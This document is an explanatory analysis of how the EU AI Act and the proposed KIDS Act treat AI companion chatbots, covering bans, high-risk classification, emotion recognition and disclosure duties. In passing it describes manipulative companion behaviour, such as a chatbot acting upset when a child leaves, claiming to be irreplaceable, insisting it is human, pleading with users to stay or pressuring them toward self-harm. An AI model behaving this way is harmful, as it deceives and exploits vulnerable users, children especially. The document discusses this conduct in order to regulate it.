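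The ban's application to general chatbots matters because children confide in those too. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI, 14% said they turn to it to confide. In the same age group, 40% reported using general-purpose tools at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents.

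The proposal also has problems of definition. It does not ban emotional engagement, and Roeingh doubts that providers can predict when comfort will turn into dependence, especially as the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Clear warning signs might include a chatbot acting upset when the child leaves or presenting itself as irreplaceable. But a chatbot can also feel like a friend simply because it was trained to be agreeable and empathetic, and Article 14 does not expressly address training.

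The proposal is some evidence against the broad version of the ban claim, because this part of Article 14 would add little if the AI Act already outlawed every companion that makes children dependent. This evidence is not conclusive, since EU laws often overlap and the Commission may want a rule that is easier to enforce. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the KIDS Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a separate consumer law initiative, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission had discussed addictive design in its guidelines on the AI Act, but the term does not appear in Article 5.

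### Age limits in the press and in Parliament

Some readers may have heard that the EU is banning chatbots for children under 15. TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026) made that claim in its headline two days before the Commission presented the KIDS Act. The article was based on a Reuters report about a draft and noted that the text could still change.

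The published proposal is narrower. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* page describes a limit on children under 15 creating accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. Galissaire notes that the Commission chose a notably different approach for chatbots and companions. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Her statement concerns how chatbots behave, which fits the design rules in Article 14.

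Other bodies did ask for age limits on companions, which probably adds to the confusion.

| Source | Age limit | Does it include AI companions? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's resolution, November 2025 | 16, or 13 with parental consent | Yes | None |
| Expert report for the Commission, July 2026 | No unsupervised access under 13 | Yes | None |
| KIDS Act proposal, September 2026 | 15 for creating an account alone | No, only certain social networks and video platforms | None until adopted |

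Parliament's resolution sets out political priorities and binds neither member states nor platforms, according to the summary *Protection of Minors Online*. MLex reported the expert advice in *Under-13s shouldn't be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

In its reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) pointed to its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act and said it would evaluate them in 2026. The guidelines include safeguards on certain AI features, but they are for online platforms, so they may be of limited use against a companion app that only holds private conversations.

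The KIDS Act is still a proposal. The European Commission set a deadline of 26 November 2026 for public comments (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*) and will summarise them for Parliament and the Council. Both must agree on a text before it becomes law, and they may change Article 14.

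## Whether companion chatbots are high-risk, and what they must disclose

A companion chatbot that neither ban covers may still be high-risk, which would make it subject to requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Article 6 of the AI Act gives two ways a system can be high-risk. Under Article 6(1), the system must be a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body before sale). Under Article 6(2), the system's intended purpose must match a use listed in Annex III.

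The most detailed guide to both routes is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The draft is not binding, and it predates the July 2026 amendment to the Act. Paragraph numbers below refer to the draft, and the final text may differ.

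### Therapy chatbots and AI toys

Some chatbots that offer emotional support are medical devices. The European Commission writes in a footnote to its 2026 review that the Medical Device Regulation would likely cover a chatbot whose provider markets it as addressing specific mental health conditions or guiding users through therapeutic interventions. The classification therefore depends more on marketing than on what the chatbot says. Two apps could give the same advice about panic attacks, but only the one sold as a treatment for panic disorder would likely count as a device.

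Being a medical device meets only the first condition of Article 6(1). The second is that the device must need an outside assessment, which depends on its risk class. Manufacturers can generally assess devices in the lowest class themselves, but higher classes need an outside assessor. Software that informs treatment decisions usually falls into a higher class, so a chatbot that delivers therapy for depression would probably be high-risk. This route does not apply to an app marketed only for friendship.

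It is less clear whether AI toys are high-risk. Toy safety law is one of the laws listed in Annex I, so the main question for a talking doll is whether its chatbot is a safety component. Befriending a child is not a safety function, but a component also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger someone's health or safety. The European Commission counts incorrect outputs as possible malfunctions, and psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to perform ordinary tasks (paragraphs 39 and 41). A doll that could realistically tell a child to do something dangerous might therefore meet this test. The Commission says that a connected toy that uses AI only to recommend music does not (paragraph 47).

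Toy manufacturers can sometimes avoid the outside assessor by following harmonised standards, the EU's official technical standards. The Commission cites recital 15 of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, under which that choice does not affect whether the toy is high-risk. A conversational doll is therefore much more likely to count as high-risk than a companion app on an adult's phone.

### None of the eight areas covers companionship

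Annex III lists uses in eight areas:

1. Biometrics
2. Critical infrastructure
3. Education and vocational training
4. Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
5. Essential services, whether private or public, and public benefits
6. Law enforcement
7. Borders, migration and asylum
8. Administration of justice and democratic processes

The list does not include friendship, romance or emotional support, and the European Commission describes the uses within each area as exhaustive (paragraph 65). The uses listed under essential services, which may sound like the closest fit, are decisions about people, such as whether they qualify for benefits, how creditworthy they are or how urgently they need an ambulance.

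A companion chatbot can still become high-risk through a second function. For example, if its provider also sells it as a tutor that evaluates what students have learned, the education area would probably cover that purpose.

Similarly, if a provider presents a general assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose (paragraph 12). Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. An assistant that people confide in could therefore be high-risk, but the reason would be that its provider had not consistently excluded uses such as screening job applicants.

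### Emotion recognition

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) raises the strongest argument for classing companion chatbots as high-risk, which is that point 1(c) of Annex III covers emotion recognition, and much of what a companion does is respond to feelings.

The argument works for only some companions because of how the Act defines an emotion recognition system. Such a system must have the purpose of identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the General Data Protection Regulation, the AI Act does not require that the data could identify the person, so a provider cannot escape the definition by saying that its app never uses a voice to identify the speaker.

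The Commission does not consider typed words biometric data. Both its 2025 guidelines and the 2026 draft illustrate this with a system that infers emotions from text to determine the tone of an article. A companion chatbot that reads a user's personal messages is a different case, but the same reasoning should apply, because the content of a message does not measure the body or how someone moves. The Commission does, however, treat keystroke patterns as biometric data, because they capture the way a person types.

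| What the companion uses to infer mood | Biometric data? | High-risk on this ground? |
|---|---|---|
| The words a user types | No | No |
| A transcript of what the user said | Probably not | Probably not |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | Yes |
| Tone or pitch of voice | Yes | Yes |
| Facial expressions on a video call | Yes | Yes |
| Heart rate from a smartwatch | Yes | Yes |

The entry on transcripts is an inference from the Commission's treatment of text. The others follow its examples closely.

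In paragraph 173, the European Commission writes that the Act does not specifically classify "language-based AI social companions" as high-risk, but that some might be if their providers intend them to infer emotions from, for example, voice or video calls. (The paragraph cites point 1(b), which concerns biometric categorisation, but this is evidently a mistake for point 1(c).) In another example, a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood and suggests ways to feel better counts as emotion recognition even if only the wearer sees the results, so a companion's provider could not avoid that label by arguing that the user's conversations with it are private.

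The hardest cases will probably be voice companions that never label an emotion. A model that processes sound directly might answer a shaky voice more gently without recording that the user is sad. Whether inferring emotion is one of its purposes would depend on how the provider presents the app. That is easy to decide if the app is advertised as hearing how its user feels, but harder if the provider says nothing about emotion.

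Detecting a smile or a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion or intention. Detecting tiredness or pain does not count, because these are physical states. Since inferring intentions does count, a safety feature that infers suicidal intent from a user's voice could make an otherwise ordinary companion chatbot high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but companion chatbots are unlikely to qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their health, interests or behaviour. A companion that analyses a user's mood and adapts to it almost certainly does this.

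The Act's test here is what kind of data the system uses, not how much it learns about the user or what it does with that knowledge. Somewhat oddly, a companion that detects boredom through a webcam is high-risk on this ground, but one that infers severe depression from a year of typed messages is not.

### Why the underlying model does not settle the question

Calling a companion a general-purpose AI model does not make it high-risk either, because high-risk status applies to AI systems. A companion is a system built on a model that can perform many tasks, with an interface, a character and often a memory added. The Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and providers of certain models must also mitigate systemic risks.

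According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the disclosure rules in Article 50 cover AI systems, including general-purpose chatbots, but do not explicitly apply to AI models (paragraphs 26 and 27).

Under Article 25, a start-up can also become responsible for a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of someone else's system in a way that makes that system high-risk. One example would be turning a general voice assistant into a companion that detects sadness in its user's voice.

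### What the 2026 review found

In its 2026 review, the Commission considered whether to change the Annex III list. One member state asked whether self-help or therapy chatbots outside the Medical Device Regulation should be high-risk, since they influence decisions about mental health and may process sensitive data. Respondents to a public consultation in mid-2025, which drew 547 responses, also repeatedly mentioned companion and mental support chatbots. About a fifth of respondents wanted to add to or extend Annex III, though not necessarily to cover companions.

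In paragraph 35, the European Commission says that self-help chatbots that are medical devices must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, and that the most harmful self-help chatbots may fall under the bans in Article 5. Most of the others match no use in Annex III, with exceptions such as chatbots that recognise emotions. The Commission adds that the disclosure duties in Article 50 may reduce some of the risks, and that it will see how the existing rules work in practice before considering changes to Annex III.

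Paragraph 46 takes the same approach to companion chatbots. They may be banned if they manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities in a harmful way, and they may be high-risk if their design includes emotion recognition. The Commission plans to monitor both companion and mental support chatbots closely in the coming years and to collect evidence on whether existing law is adequate.

This is strong evidence against the unqualified claim that companion chatbots are high-risk. The Commission would have had no reason to discuss adding them to the high-risk list if they were already on it. But the review does not show that they pose little risk. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, and many member states thought it too early to change the list. The Commission also studied 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 and did not flag companion chatbots as a problem from that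 research. This is only weak evidence of low risk, because the database contained only brief summaries, mostly drawn from media coverage.

### Why the Commission cannot simply add companions

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a measure it can adopt without a full legislative procedure. But a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

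A text-based companion does not meet the first condition, however serious the evidence of harm. The Commission could perhaps argue that mental health support counts as an essential private service, although it did not do so in its review. That argument would be much harder to make for a chatbot that offers friendship or romance.

Putting all companion chatbots on the high-risk list would require a ninth area, and Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create one. The European Commission left the areas out of its 2026 review because it has until 2 August 2028 to examine them. For minors, the Commission has already proposed a separate law, the KIDS Act.

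### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

The duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a companion chatbot is high-risk. On 20 July, the European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines on these duties, but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready. Like the Commission's other guidelines, they are not binding.

Under Article 50(1), the provider must design the companion so that people learn they are interacting with an AI system by the start of their first interaction. The European Commission lists AI companions and robotic companion pets among the systems covered. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant" or a statement that the app "uses LLMs". If children may use the companion, they must be able to understand the notice.

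One prominent notice before the first interaction is enough for most chatbots. But in paragraph 40, the Commission writes that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may form emotional attachments or dependencies, and it gives AI companions as the example. A companion must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks, or when the conversation suggests that the user is confused. A character that stays in role and insists it is human would therefore break the rule, even if the app displayed a correct notice at the start.

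Providers do not have to give the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt" for an average member of the likely audience. It adds that providers cannot rely on the exception if the general public, including vulnerable people, can access the system. On that reading, the provider of a consumer companion app could almost never use the exception, even by arguing that anyone who downloads an "AI girlfriend" knows what it is.

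Consumer law may require disclosure earlier. The Commission notes that the use of AI may be an essential characteristic of a companion app, in which case the trader would have to disclose it before the customer is bound by a contract. That duty applies even if the use of AI is obvious.

### Marking, emotion recognition and deepfakes

The other duties in Article 50 depend on what the companion produces or analyses.

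| Duty | Who must comply | Example for a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Marking generated content, Article 50(2) | Provider | A machine-readable mark in a selfie of the character |
| Notice of emotion recognition, Article 50(3) | Deployer | A message before a video call that the app will analyse the user's expressions |
| Labelling deepfakes, Article 50(4) | Deployer | A visible or audible label on a company's video of a cloned celebrity |

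Marking covers text, images, audio and video, so it applies to a companion's ordinary messages as well as its pictures. Very short outputs, such as single words, are exempt. Live content that nobody records or stores may also be exempt if marking is not technically feasible and the user knows an AI is generating it. This could exempt some voice calls. The provider must also make available a way to detect its marks. This mainly helps people who come across the content elsewhere, since software reads the marks and users may never see them.

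The duty to notify people of emotion recognition may have a gap, because it falls on the deployer and private users have no such duty. The company behind the app may be both provider and deployer if it runs the emotion recognition under its own authority. The European Commission seems to assume something like this in its example of a computer game that tells players, before it starts, that it records their faces and captures their emotions. But a company could argue that it only supplies the system and that the user operates it. Where the duty applies, the deployer only has to say that the system is operating. Any duty to explain why it is used comes from data protection law.

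Deepfakes are images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include realistic people who could plausibly exist. A lifelike avatar could therefore be a deepfake, but probably not if users know the character is artificial and do not expect a real person. A company offering a companion with a celebrity's cloned voice has more reason to label it. Someone who privately recreates a dead relative's voice does not have to label it, but the provider of the tool must still mark the output.

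A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. National authorities generally enforce these duties, but the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office could therefore supervise a large AI developer's own companion chatbot while a national authority supervises a start-up's companion built on the same model.

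### What disclosure cannot do

The European Commission says the notice is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on a system and judge how far to trust it (paragraph 28). The notice helps someone who believes they are talking to a human, but it does much less for someone who knows the companion is artificial and still loses sleep using it. Some Replika users became emotionally dependent on the chatbot even though it is openly sold as an AI.

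Reminders may interrupt a long session or help a child who has started to confuse the character with a person, but the Commission warns that people can get used to notices and stop paying attention to them. Article 50 does not require the provider to limit how long people use the companion, offer help to a user in distress, or stop the companion from pleading with users to stay.

A notice does not protect the provider from the bans either. Under Recital 137 of the Act, complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful. A companion can tell its user every hour that it is an AI and still pressure them into harming themselves. The ban on exploiting age can still apply when a child knows the companion is artificial.
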